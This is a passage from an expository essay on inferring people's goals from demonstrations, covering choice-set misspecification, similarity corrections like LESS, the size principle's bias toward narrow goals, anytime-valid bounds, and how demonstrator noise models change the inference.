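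Only the options the student was choosing between count, and the observer can be wrong about which those were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shop that sells two packs of peanuts, where a shopper notices only the expensive one in flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. Similarly, the student may have walked to the farther café because she had never heard of the nearer one. An observer who assumes that she knows the town and chooses optimally would then be certain that she insists on A, even though her walk is no evidence of that.

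Freedman and colleagues simulated errors like this in small grid worlds containing lava. The worst results came when the best route was on the robot's list but not the person's, and the person also had routes that weren't on the robot's list. In one case the person had only bad routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. All the other routes on the robot's list were shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long routes through lava.

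In the same experiments, robots that assumed too few options tended to be overconfident, and those that assumed too many tended to be underconfident. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. This advice doesn't work well when the observer is comparing a narrow goal with a broad one. If the student knows of two equally near cafés and the observer's map shows five, the ratio for "café A" is 5 when it should be 2, so the extra options make the observer more confident of the narrow goal. The simulations also mostly used randomly generated option sets, which Freedman and colleagues call unrealistic.

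Outside a grid world, the observer isn't given a list of possible behaviours. Chen and colleagues deal with this problem in their 2026 work on social relationships. Suppose Alice and Bob buy a single burrito and take turns biting it. This suggests that they are close, but the evidence is much weaker if they couldn't afford a second one, because sharing may then have been the only way for both to eat.

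Chen and colleagues give a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, the story, the observed action and the question the observer is trying to answer, and it typically proposes two to four other actions the pair might have taken. In separate queries, the language model rates every action for how well it achieves the pair's goal, how much effort it takes and how much it exposes them to each other. An inverse-planning model then uses these ratings to calculate the posterior.

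They call the result a "local" set, meaning the comparisons an observer might make after seeing the action, not everything the pair could have done. This is plausible psychology, but it weakens the original argument for the size penalty, which relied on the probabilities of everything the demonstrator might do adding up to one. Here they add up to one only within a list that the language model wrote after seeing what happened. If the model lists two other cafés as near as A, the ratio for "café A" is 3, and if it lists four, the ratio is 5.

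Chen and colleagues generated the alternatives 20 times for each version of each story to limit the effect of chance. After looking at the model's errors, they also added a rule that sometimes gives extra weight to the alternatives most relevant to the question. The model's predictions correlated with people's average judgments at about 0.99. But every version of the model they compared used the same alternatives, so this result doesn't show that people think of the same ones. In an earlier study, *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017), people ranked 47 choices by how strongly each revealed a preference, and a model that infers preferences from choices gave similar rankings. The experimenters supplied the options in that study.

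### Counting near-identical behaviours

Even a complete list of optimal behaviours can be divided more or less finely. The division can change the likelihood ratio even when it depends on something unrelated to what the student wants, such as how many doors each café has. Suppose the two cafés are equally near, and B has three doors while A has one. An observer who lists walks by destination counts two optimal behaviours under "any café", so a walk to A favours "café A" by a ratio of 2. An observer who lists them by door counts four, and the ratio is 4. If A has the three doors instead, a walk to one of them has a likelihood of 1/3 under "café A" and 1/4 under "any café", so the ratio falls to 4/3.

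In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested whether people's choices depend on this kind of duplication. They showed people a grid with an obstacle in the middle and asked them to choose a route around it. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw the same grid with two more routes added on the right, similar to the one already there. A Boltzmann model that counts each route separately predicted that the share going left would drop to 23%, but 41% of the 37 participants went left.

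Their alternative model, LESS (short for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections"), divides the weight of each behaviour by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

P(ξ | R) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′).

Here s measures how similar two behaviours are, and it falls as their features diverge. Three identical routes each get a third of the weight they would have had alone, so together they count as one. LESS predicted that 47.5% would still go left, which is closer than 23% to the actual share. People's choices still shifted slightly towards the ordinary model's prediction. For the student, LESS gives a ratio of 2 however many doors each café has.

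People also seem to discount trivial variety when they judge others. In *People use inverse planning to rationally seek social information from objects*, Schachner reports that people expected to learn more about a stranger from their choice among objects when the objects differed in style than when they differed only in colour.

Without the correction, a robot using the ordinary Boltzmann model learns too little from a demonstrated behaviour that has many near-copies, because the copies take up much of the probability, and too much from one that has few. In simulations, Bobu and colleagues found that LESS recovered the true reward better than the ordinary model when the simulated people chose according to LESS, and worse when they chose according to the ordinary model. The case for LESS therefore depends on how people actually choose, and the evidence on that is one small study of routes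 on a grid.

Bobu and colleagues also had twelve people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. There are too many possible movements to list, so the program compared each demonstration with a random sample of them. When it learned from a single demonstration, LESS gave more consistent conclusions across samples than the ordinary model in two of the three tasks. When it learned from all twelve demonstrations together, the ordinary model was more consistent. Bobu and colleagues think this is because a few unusual demonstrations dominate the ordinary model's conclusions whichever sample it uses. They don't know which model was more accurate.

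LESS also requires a choice of features for measuring how similar two behaviours are. If the only feature is distance walked, a walk to A and a walk to an equally near B count as identical, all four door-by-door walks get the same weight, and the ratio goes back to 4. The observer has to include the destination as a feature, even though a student who wants any café doesn't care which one they reach.

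The same problem comes up in training language models on human preferences, where people compare pairs of answers and a program learns a reward function from their choices. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that adding near-copies of an answer, such as one with an adjective swapped for a synonym, can substantially change the reward that the standard method learns. That method ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others, so extra copies of a weak answer favour the answers that beat it. Their remedy resembles LESS in giving less weight to answers that are similar to many others in the data.

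## How quickly belief moves to a narrow goal, and what stops it

At the supper table, the ordered goal began at odds of 1 to 4, and two suppers brought it level with the broad one. The general rule is simplest if the observer measures the prior in bits, where each bit halves a goal's probability. Suppose the narrow goal starts b bits behind the broad one, and each demonstration favours it by a factor of r. If the demonstrations keep fitting both goals, the narrow one draws level after

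n = b / log₂(r)

demonstrations. The ordered goal at the supper table was two bits behind and gained one bit at each supper.

Suppose a mechanic fits two parts, A and C, in every repair. The narrow goal is "A then C", and the broad goal is "A and C in any order". A mechanic who doesn't care about the order starts with A half the time, so r is 2. Suppose also that the narrow goal starts three bits behind, at odds of 1 to 8. If the mechanic starts with A every time, the two goals are equally likely after three repairs. After five, the odds are 4 to 1 for the narrow goal, a probability of 80%.

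One such prior gives a goal lower probability the longer its description is. *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that learns small grid games, such as trapping a rabbit or giving checkmate, from five or fewer demonstrations. Each hypothesis is a rule about which cells the player may click. A grammar builds the rules through a series of random choices, and a rule's prior depends on how probable those choices are. Testing the cell next to the clicked one, for example, adds about three bits more to a rule's description than testing the clicked cell itself, because specifying the direction takes extra choices.

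A three-bit lead disappears quickly in these games. The modelled player chooses evenly among the clicks a rule permits, and some boards have as many as 400 cells. If one rule permits one click and another permits ten, the narrower rule gains 3.3 bits over the other with every click.

The prior still matters. When Silver and colleagues gave every rule the same prior, the program's success rate on new boards fell from 100% to 44% in the checkmate game and to 78% in the rabbit chase, but stayed at 100% in the other four games. The success rates alone don't show whether the faulty rules were too narrow or wrong in some other way.

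### Refutation by counterexample

A single repair in which C goes on before A rules out "A then C", however far ahead that goal was. How soon to expect such a repair depends on f, the fraction of the broad goal's behaviours that the narrow goal also permits. If the mechanic has the broad goal and picks evenly among its behaviours, n repairs in a row will all fit the narrow goal with probability fⁿ. Under the same assumption r is 1/f, so those n repairs give a likelihood ratio of (1/f)ⁿ in favour of the narrow goal, which is the reciprocal of that probability. When f is 1/2, a mechanic who doesn't care about the order has a 1 in 32 chance of starting with A five times in a row, and if that happens, the likelihood ratio favours the false, narrow goal by 32 to 1.

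The next table shows how many demonstrations a narrow goal needs to make up a three-bit deficit, and how likely a demonstrator with the broad goal is to produce them.

| Share of the broad goal's behaviours that the narrow goal permits | Demonstrations needed | Chance that they all fit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 12.2% |
| 50% | 3 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 1 | 10% |

A goal that is only slightly too narrow stays consistent with the demonstrations for longer than a much narrower one, but each consistent demonstration raises its probability relative to the true goal by less. The two therefore have about the same chance of becoming as probable as the true goal.

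That chance has a ceiling. If the broad goal is true, a fixed narrow goal has a probability of at most 1/K of ever reaching a likelihood ratio of K. To prove this, list every sequence of demonstrations that brings the ratio to K or more for the first time, and end each sequence at that point. Each one is at least K times as probable under the narrow goal as under the broad goal, because that is what the ratio measures. Their total probability under the broad goal is therefore at most 1/K times their total under the narrow goal. The total under the narrow goal can't exceed 1, because no two of these sequences can happen together. Hence

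P(the ratio ever reaches K | the broad goal is true) ≤ 1/K.

This is a case of Ville's inequality (1939), which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls "quite tight" in practice. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains it through gambling, where the chance of ever doubling your money in a series of fair bets is at most one half. The indifferent mechanic's repairs are fair bets of this kind, and each one either doubles the ratio for "A then C" or reduces it to zero.

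The limit holds even if the observer checks the ratio after every repair and can stop watching at any moment. Fowlie (2021), in *Derivation of Kerridge's law*, gives a version for posteriors. The probability that the true hypothesis ends with a posterior below p is at most p/(1 − p) times the prior odds in favour of all the false hypotheses together. An observer who plans to stop only when the true hypothesis looks improbable may therefore watch forever. For the mechanic, with a posterior of 20% for the broad goal and prior odds of 1 to 8 in favour of the narrow one, the bound is 1/4 × 1/8, or 1/32, which is the chance of five A-first repairs in a row under the broad goal.

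All of this depends on having the right probabilities for the broad goal. If an indifferent mechanic starts with A nine times in ten out of habit, an observer who assumes equal shares still doubles the ratio after each A-first repair, but the chance of five in a row is 59% instead of 3%. (Each repair also has to be a fresh choice, and the mechanic must never slip, since one slip would rule out a narrow goal that was true.)

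The philosopher Pruss (2012) points out that if the likelihoods are correct, belief in the true hypothesis may not reach certainty, but it can't be guaranteed to fall to zero. With incorrect likelihoods, that fall can be guaranteed. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) consider a program that assumes each hypothesis gives equal probability to every answer it counts as correct, then picks the likeliest hypothesis. They prove that this program can fail however many correct demonstrations it sees.

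Suppose a question has 101 correct answers, and a mistaken marking scheme accepts 100 answers, of which only one is correct. The demonstrator always gives that one. Each demonstration favours the mistaken scheme over the correct one by 101 to 100, because the mistaken scheme accepts fewer answers. No demonstration contradicts the mistaken scheme, so after 1,000 of them the ratio is about 21,000 to 1. A program that adopts the mistaken scheme and picks evenly among the answers it accepts will be right about one time in a hundred.

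Joshi and colleagues also consider a program that assumes the demonstrator could have any preference among correct answers. This removes the size penalty, so the program may choose a scheme that is too broad and get new questions wrong.

### Goals that fit whatever happens

The 1/K limit applies to a narrow goal that the observer fixed before the demonstrations began. If there are many narrow goals, some will fit whatever the demonstrator does.

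On the warehouse floor, the shortest routes to the man's destination cover 34 intermediate tiles, and each route crosses nine of them. Each of the 34 tiles gives a possible goal, "go there by way of this tile". If he zigzags, alternating east and north, his walk fits nine of these goals, and the odds of each relative to "reach the destination" rise by a factor of between 1.8 and 2.5. But the walk also rules out the other 25. If the 34 goals split 10% of the prior equally, and "reach the destination" had the remaining 90%, the zigzag lowers the 34 goals' combined probability to about 6%.

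A walk of five tiles east and then five north has the opposite effect. It is the only shortest route that crosses the corner tile, so the odds of "go by way of the corner" against just reaching the end rise by a factor of 252. The combined probability of the 34 goals rises from 10% to 55%. But people often walk in straight lines, and in that case the equal-shares assumption is wrong again.

The narrowest goals are to replay an exact behaviour, such as "take precisely this route". Suppose a broad goal has 100 optimal behaviours, and for each one the observer also considers the goal "do exactly this". If all 101 goals have the same prior, a single demonstration rules out 99 of the replay goals and favours the remaining one over the broad goal by 100 to 1. The observer is then 99% sure that the demonstrator wanted exactly that behaviour.

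The observer can reach such a strong conclusion from one demonstration because the replay goals had 100/101 of the prior between them. The observer was already 99% sure that the demonstrator had some goal of this kind, and the demonstration only identified which one.

Now suppose the replay goals share 10% of the prior, or 0.1% each, and the broad goal has the other 90%. After one demonstration, multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.1% for the one replay goal that still fits and 90% × 1/100 = 0.9% for the broad goal, so the probability of exact replay is still 10%. A second, identical demonstration reduces the broad goal's product to 0.009%, and the probability of exact replay rises to about 92%. If the second demonstration is different, it falls to zero.

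| Prior share of the replay goals | After one demonstration | After two identical ones | After two different ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 99.99% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 92% | 0% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 0% |

The jump to 92% is reasonable. A demonstrator with the broad goal would repeat the first behaviour only once in a hundred times.

The observer judges a family of goals by averaging the likelihoods of its members, weighted by their priors. Before the first demonstration, the replay family and the broad goal both give each of the 100 behaviours a probability of 1/100, so the first demonstration can't favour either one. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) proves that when a hypothesis is true, the odds against it neither rise nor fall on average, even if the alternative is a mixture of many possibilities. The 1/K limit therefore holds for a family as well as for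 a single goal, as long as the observer fixes the weights in advance.

Whether a few demonstrations leave an observer overconfident thus depends on how the prior divides probability among families of goals. Making each narrow goal a few bits less probable than the broad one may not be enough to prevent overconfidence. If there are 1,000 narrow goals, each three bits (a factor of eight) less probable than the broad goal, their combined prior probability is 125 times that of the broad goal.

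In Silver and colleagues' prior, each extra test lowers a rule's prior probability. But the prior is also spread evenly over the number of tests, up to a very high maximum, so rules with many tests together have nearly all of the probability. Their program keeps only the 25 best rules it finds, so the number of long rules probably has little effect in practice.

Statisticians have argued about replay-like hypotheses since at least the 1960s. One of them, George Barnard, complained in 1972 that there is always a rival hypothesis "that things just had to turn out the way they actually did". Allan Birnbaum published a proof of the likelihood principle in 1962 but later turned against it, citing an example of this sort. In the example, an observer takes one reading from an instrument that is either exact or very imprecise. Whatever the reading is, the hypothesis that the instrument is exact and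 the true value equals the reading has at least 100 times the likelihood of any hypothesis in which the instrument is imprecise.

Lew (2015), in *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing', 'evil demon'*, replies that this comparison mixes up two questions. If the observer wants to know whether the instrument is exact, the true value is a side issue and can be averaged out. A single reading then favours neither answer, and two identical readings favour the exact instrument by at least 100 to 1. The same arithmetic applies to the replay goals, which as a family have a ratio of 1 after one demonstration and 100 after two identical ones.

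The philosopher Deborah Mayo finds appeals to the prior inadequate. In *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (Error Statistics, 2014), she argues that a hypothesis someone constructs to fit the data can be plausible. It then has the same prior and likelihood ratio as if they had proposed it beforehand, but she argues that the evidence for it is weaker.

The objection has little force against an observer whose prior covered every goal from the start, because it makes no difference when that observer notices a particular goal. It is a serious problem for a program that generates goals to explain a demonstration it has already seen. To set a fair prior, the program would have to account for all the goals it would have proposed if the demonstrator had acted differently. Otherwise, it gives too much prior probability to goals that were constructed to fit the demonstration. Silver and colleagues'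 program does construct its rules from the demonstrations, but its grammar fixed each rule's prior probability in advance.

### Learning from positive examples alone

An observer who doesn't assume equal shares might still learn the goal from enough demonstrations. Linguists have long argued about a similar question, because children hear mostly correct sentences and still learn which ones are wrong. *One Model for the Learning of Language* (2017) cites a result by Chater and Vitányi that a learner without tight built-in constraints could identify the right language from positive examples alone. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) points out that the result requires the examples to come from a computable probability distribution. The result also doesn't show that anyone could learn every such language with limited time and data.

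Computer scientists have asked how many positive examples a learner needs to predict, with few errors, which new items a rule accepts. According to *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025), work since 1987 had produced mostly negative results. If the learner knows nothing about how often different items come up, almost no interesting class of rules can be learned from positive examples, not even rules that accept everything on one side of a straight line.

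An example shows why. A kitchen can make 10,000 dishes, and a diner will eat any of them except one. Half of all the plates that leave the kitchen happen to be that dish, and the rest are spread evenly over the others. The observer sees only the plates that the diner eats. After 100 of these, at least 9,900 dishes remain unseen, and the hated one is somewhere among them. If the observer predicts that the diner will refuse every unseen dish, the prediction is wrong for nearly half of all plates. If the observer predicts that the diner will eat everything, it is wrong for exactly half. Guessing some of each does no better, and a longer menu would defeat a more patient observer. (Arrange the dishes in a circle, and a straight line can cut off any one of them, which is why the problem affects lines too.)

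The observer could solve the problem by looking at the kitchen's records. One dish makes up half the orders but never appears among the plates the diner eats, so it must be the one the diner refuses. Lee and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, for a learner given unlabelled samples from a reference distribution as well as positive examples. Anything common in the real distribution must not be too rare in the reference distribution, but the two needn't otherwise match.

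Every class of rules with a finite VC dimension then becomes learnable. The VC dimension is the largest number of items that rules in the class can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. In the simplest case, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the VC dimension divided by ε², where ε is the tolerated error rate. For straight lines in a plane, the dimension is 3, so an error rate of 10% takes about 300 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The observer of the mechanic reached 80% after only five repairs, but had just two goals to consider and assumed exact probabilities for both.

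Practitioners often choose the rule that covers the positive examples and as few of the reference samples as possible. This is the same preference for small hypotheses, with size measured by how much of the reference a rule accepts. Lee and colleagues show that it can go wrong when the reference includes items that never occur in reality. Suppose the observer uses another restaurant's records as the reference, and that restaurant serves many dishes that this kitchen never makes. A rule that excludes all of those dishes but accepts the one the diner hates may look smaller than the true rule.

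One remedy is to solve the problem repeatedly, each time concentrating on the region where the previous solution might be wrong, then accept only the items that every solution accepts. The combined rule may not belong to the original class, and provably no method restricted to that class can always succeed.

Doing one acceptable thing is easier than saying which behaviours are acceptable. For the easier task, Joshi and colleagues give a method that ignores size. The program starts with equal weights on all the candidate marking schemes and gives the answer whose accepting schemes have the most total weight. It then sees a correct answer from the demonstrator, but isn't told whether its own was right. It deletes every scheme that rejects the demonstrator's answer, and doubles the weight of every remaining scheme that rejects its own.

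If the demonstrator is always correct, this program makes at most log₂ N mistakes with N candidate schemes, or at most nine for a thousand schemes. Each mistake doubles the true scheme's weight, which starts at 1. The total weight never rises above its starting value of N, because the program picks the answer with the most weight behind it, so the schemes it deletes weigh at least as much as the ones it doubles. The true scheme's weight therefore can't exceed N, which limits the number of doublings.

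The task is even easier if the program may give k answers and needs only one to be right. The number of demonstrations it needs then grows with log N / log k instead of log N. Joshi and colleagues proved this for optimal demonstrators, and *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) extended it to demonstrators of any quality.

In the mechanic's job, even the single-answer program would fit A before C from the first day, because both goals permit that order. It would make no mistakes but would never learn whether the order mattered.

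## What demonstrator noise does to the preference for narrow goals

A commuter arrives each morning at an empty car park with 1,000 spaces. A hundred of them are in the shade, and ten of those are next to the lift. Her goal may be broad (any shaded space) or narrow (a space by the lift).

If the driver is an optimal demonstrator, each morning she parks by the lift multiplies the odds of the narrow goal by 10, and a single morning parked elsewhere in the shade reduces them to zero. But a driver who wants to park by the lift will sometimes get distracted and park somewhere else. The effect of such slips depends on how the observer models them.

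Suppose first that she is a Boltzmann demonstrator, so the probability of each space is proportional to exp(β × reward). A space that satisfies her goal has a reward of 1 and any other space has a reward of 0. If k of the N spaces satisfy the goal, each of those k has probability

exp(β) / (k exp(β) + N − k),

and each of the others has probability 1 / (k exp(β) + N − k). The table shows what one morning does to the odds of the narrow goal against the broad one. The last column assumes that the narrow goal starts at odds of 1 to 1,000.

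| Beta | Odds multiplied by, if she parks by the lift | Odds multiplied by, if she parks elsewhere in the shade | Mornings by the lift before the goals are level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 0.043 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.12 | 8 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.42 | 49 |

If the demonstrator is noisy, the preference for the narrow goal grows more slowly, but exceptions don't rule that goal out. When beta is 3, a morning elsewhere in the shade cuts the odds of the narrow goal by a factor of about eight, and three more mornings by the lift more than restore them.

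With a noisy demonstrator, the preference for the narrow goal also depends on how many spaces satisfy neither goal. If the owner opens another 9,000 spaces in full sun, the ratio for a morning by the lift falls from 6.4 to 2.2 when beta is 5. For an optimal demonstrator it would stay at 10, because she would never use the new spaces.

### Holding the success rate fixed

The observer could instead assume that she gets what she wants nine mornings in ten, whichever goal she has. This amounts to setting s to 0.9 for both goals in the specification formula of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. (The table-setting program of Shah and colleagues also allows for errors.)

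Under the narrow goal, the ten spaces by the lift share a probability of 0.9, so each gets 0.09. Under the broad goal, a hundred spaces share it, so each gets 0.009. The ratio is still 10, as it was for an optimal demonstrator. If she parks elsewhere in the shade, the broad goal gives that space 0.009, while the narrow goal divides the remaining 0.1 among 990 spaces. This multiplies the odds of the narrow goal by about 0.011, which roughly cancels the evidence from two mornings when she parked by the lift.

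| Where she parks | Beta fixed at 3 | Success rate fixed at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| By the lift | 2.4 | 10 |
| Elsewhere in the shade | 0.12 | 0.011 |
| In the sun | 2.4 | 0.91 |

The two columns differ because narrow goals are harder to hit when beta is fixed. When beta is 3, each unwanted space is only a twentieth as likely as a wanted one, but there are far more unwanted spaces. A commuter who wants shade gets it on 69% of mornings, while one who wants to be by the lift succeeds on only 17%. Successes under the narrow goal are spread over a tenth as many spaces, which would favour it by a factor of 10 if both commuters succeeded equally often. Multiplying that 10 by 17/69 gives the ratio of about 2.4.

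The last row is odder because a morning in the sun satisfies neither goal, yet with beta fixed, it is as strong evidence for the narrow goal as a morning by the lift. This happens because a commuter with the narrow goal, which is harder to achieve, would fail more often.

If the observer raises the assumed success rate from 90% to 99%, a morning by the lift still multiplies the odds of the narrow goal by 10, but an exception now multiplies them by 0.001 instead of 0.011. In this model, the assumed noise level affects how far the odds fall after an exception, but not how fast they rise without one.

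### Whether narrow goals are harder to hit

Which model is better depends on the task. A fixed success rate seems more sensible for the commuter, because a space by the lift is no harder to drive into than any other. A darts player who aims at the bullseye will miss more often than one who only wants to hit the board, as a fixed beta implies.

Some evidence comes from a computer game in which players launch a ball by choosing its power and angle. In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues asked people to invent their own goals for the game. One player wanted to land the ball in a grey basket, with bonus points for breaking boxes. Players wrote scoring rules for each goal and recorded at least six attempts at it. The researchers translated the goals into small programs that score any shot. With 100 power levels and 360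 angles, they could simulate all 36,000 possible shots and score each one.

They also measured how much of the top score a player would lose by slightly missing the best shot. Players scored lower on average on goals where small errors lost more of the score, with a correlation of −0.52. Goals that required precision were therefore harder to achieve in this game, which counts against a fixed success rate. This doesn't quite test the effect of size, though, because a goal that requires precision can still have many winning shots scattered across the range.

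They also found that goals with longer programs tended to reward a slightly larger share of the possible shots, probably because players used the extra clauses to add bonuses. The correlations were weak, at about 0.2, but they mean that a prior against long descriptions would not reliably have penalised narrow goals.

Davidson and colleagues then tried to infer goals from the attempts. They kept 354 goals and modelled the players with a softmax, which is the Boltzmann formula written with a temperature (1/beta) instead of beta. The temperature that best fitted the players' shots was 1.243, but this number is hard to interpret alone because it depends on how the researchers scaled the scores. The likelihoods are more informative. The fitted model made the players' actual shots only about twice as probable (by geometric mean) as choosing at random would. With this much noise, a smaller goal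 probably keeps little of the advantage it would have with an optimal player.

The model also blurs the scores so that near misses earn some credit. With the fitted settings, an isolated winning shot keeps about 18% of its value after blurring, while one in the middle of a wide winning region keeps nearly all of it. The modelled player is therefore even less reliable at goals that only a few isolated shots satisfy, which further weakens the preference for those goals.

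The program chose from between two and eight goals that players had invented for the same level, and it picked the right one more often than chance at every number of options. This accuracy result doesn't show whether the program's mistakes were mostly goals that were too narrow.

### Assuming the wrong amount of noise

An observer who overestimates beta can become confident of a narrow goal that the demonstrations hardly ever satisfy. Suppose the commuter wants any space in the shade but is so distracted that her beta is 1. She parks in the sun on 77% of mornings, by the lift on 2%, and elsewhere in the shade on 21%. An observer who assumes a beta of 3 multiplies the odds of the narrow goal by 2.4 each time she parks in the sun and by 0.12 each time she parks elsewhere in the shade. The sunny mornings are frequent enough to outweigh the others, so the odds grow by a factor of about 1.3 per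 morning on average and have typically risen about 200-fold after 20 mornings.

(A third hypothesis, that she doesn't care where she parks, would do better than either goal. The observer goes wrong partly by leaving it out.)

Underestimating beta does less harm here. If the demonstrator's beta is really 3 and the observer assumes 1, the evidence still favours the broad goal but builds up at about half the rate.

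Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found a similar asymmetry in simulations. Their simulated people moved around a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles, and a program used five pieces of feedback to infer which colours they liked, choosing from 1,000 candidate reward functions. One version of the program assumed a beta of 1. Another first estimated beta by watching the person pursue four rewards that it already knew. The estimated beta gave much better results when people were noisier than a beta of 1 implies, but assuming 1 did about as well when they were less noisy.

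Estimating beta also helped when the errors weren't Boltzmann noise. In one test, the simulated people were short-sighted and gave too much weight to the most intense rewards. Regret is 0 if the learned reward leads to behaviour as good as the true reward would, and 1 if the behaviour is no better than random. It was 0.37 with the default beta, 0.11 with the estimated one and 0.05 for a program given the exact biases. Estimating beta did not help with people who were too optimistic about where their moves would take them. It did improve what the program learned from demonstrations in a study of seven real people using deliberately slippery controls.

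These experiments measure how useful the learned reward is, not whether it is too narrow. The paper's theory is more directly relevant because it includes the size penalty that appears as the assumed beta goes to infinity.

Ghosal and colleagues also state that if the person is optimal, the true reward has the highest likelihood whatever beta the program uses. The car park is a counterexample. If an optimal commuter wants shade and happens to park by the lift, the narrow goal has the higher likelihood at every beta above zero. The error arises because the proof drops the normalising constant. The simulations still support their advice to choose a low beta when in doubt.

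Assuming the wrong kind of noise can harm goal inference more than assuming the wrong amount. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. They used 20 small random environments with 64 possible rewards and calculated each posterior exactly. An observer who assumed Boltzmann noise when the person had some other bias could do worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. An observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength often did much better.

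Seven of the eight kinds of irrationality could make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did, provided the observer modelled them correctly. In a driving simulation, cars that planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their reward, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about it. Among cars that planned only three steps ahead, those with a large enough reward for speed swerved off the road to overtake. The behaviour of the three-step cars revealed about half the information needed to identify which of four rewards a car had.

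Chan and colleagues measured only accuracy, but the same thing can happen with narrow and broad goals. In the café example, walks to the nearer café gave the observer no information if the student was optimal, but slowly favoured the narrow goal if she was noisy. Noise weakens the preference for narrow goals when the demonstrator has many equally good options, but it can create one when the best behaviour is the same for both goals.

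### Estimating the noise from the same behaviour

An observer who doesn't know how noisy the commuter is could infer her beta and her goal together, but after a flawless run this does almost nothing to keep the observer from narrowing the goal too fast.

Suppose beta is equally likely to be 1 or 5, and she parks by the lift five mornings in a row. Those mornings would favour the narrow goal by only 2 to 1 if the observer knew that beta was 1, and by about 10,400 to 1 if the observer knew that it was 5. An observer who doesn't know beta also gets about 10,400 to 1, because the same five mornings are evidence that she is reliable. A very noisy commuter would hardly ever park in the same ten spaces five times running.

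Estimating beta does help when none of the observer's goals fits. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) calls this estimate "situational confidence". If no candidate goal explains what a person is showing a robot arm, the estimated beta falls and the robot learns less from the demonstration. In a user study, this helped the robot detect when its goals couldn't explain what people did. The estimate wouldn't reveal that a goal is too narrow if that goal fits every demonstration, because the person would then look highly reliable. It also can't show whether the right goal is missing or the noise model is wrong.

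*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone can't, in general, reveal both what someone wants and how they go about getting it. Many combinations of the two explain the behaviour equally well.

Suppose the commuter parks by the lift on three mornings out of ten and elsewhere in the shade on the other seven. The obvious explanation is that she wants shade, but she might instead want to be by the lift, succeed 30% of the time, and always end up in another shaded space when she fails. The ten mornings are about 4.6 times as probable under this second explanation as they are if she is an optimal commuter with the broad goal. The explanation is contrived, and a sensible prior would count heavily against it. But if the observer can invent a pattern of errors for each goal, even seven exceptions in ten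 won't rule out the narrow one.

People may also be careful about some things and careless about others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) therefore replaces the single beta with one for each feature of the task. The robot asks for extra demonstrations in which the person concentrates on particular features. When it learns from these, it assumes a high beta for those features and a low beta for the rest. If the commuter were thinking only about shade, her distance from the lift would be weak evidence of what she wants, but an observer with a single beta might take that distance for a requirement.

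### Mistakes made while planning

The fixed-success-rate calculation assumed that when the commuter misses the spaces by the lift, she is equally likely to park in any of the other 990, but real mistakes tend to have a pattern. Suppose that half her misses put her in one of the 20 shaded spaces nearest the lift, perhaps because a delivery van is in the way. Parking in one of those 20 then multiplies the odds of the narrow goal by 0.28 instead of 0.011. A near miss is therefore only weak evidence against the narrow goal, while a space at the far end of the shade is stronger evidence against it than before.

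*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) tests whether people reason about mistakes in this way. In one experiment, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words, and spells "paer". People concluded that it was trying to spell "pear". A Boltzmann model favoured goals such as "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". A model that allowed for confused goals, poor plans and clumsy actions matched people's judgments better overall. The Boltzmann model did slightly better on clumsy actions in a second task, in which an agent collected gems from behind locked doors.

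That experiment built on the model in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues. The agent plans a limited and somewhat random number of steps ahead, carries out that partial plan, and then plans again. It follows each plan reliably, so its errors come from not planning far enough ahead. For instance, it may use its only key on the nearest door and then find that it needed the key for another.

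Where the noise occurs affects how quickly an observer becomes confident about the goal. A Boltzmann model that chooses one action at a time treats each action as a separate chance for error, so any single action is weak evidence. If the noise is in the planning, a few actions can be enough to reveal the plan and therefore the goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the two models after observers had seen three quarters of each sequence of actions. In the block-stacking task, the planning model ranked the true word first 91% of the time and gave it an average probability of 0.90. The Boltzmann model ranked it first 96% of the time but gave it an average probability of only 0.45. In a simulated computer-intrusion task with 20 possible goals, the Boltzmann model again usually ranked the true goal first but gave it much too low a probability.

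People's confidence was closer to that of the planning model. Over ten courses of behaviour in the gem task, the average judgments of eight people correlated at 0.89 with the planning model's predictions and at 0.51 with the Boltzmann model's. But the goals in these tasks were alternatives, such as different gems or words, and none was a narrower version of another, so the results do not show that the planning model is right about narrow goals. If it does describe people well, an observer who assumes Boltzmann noise in each action will probably come to favour the narrower goal too slowly.

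### Doing without a noise model

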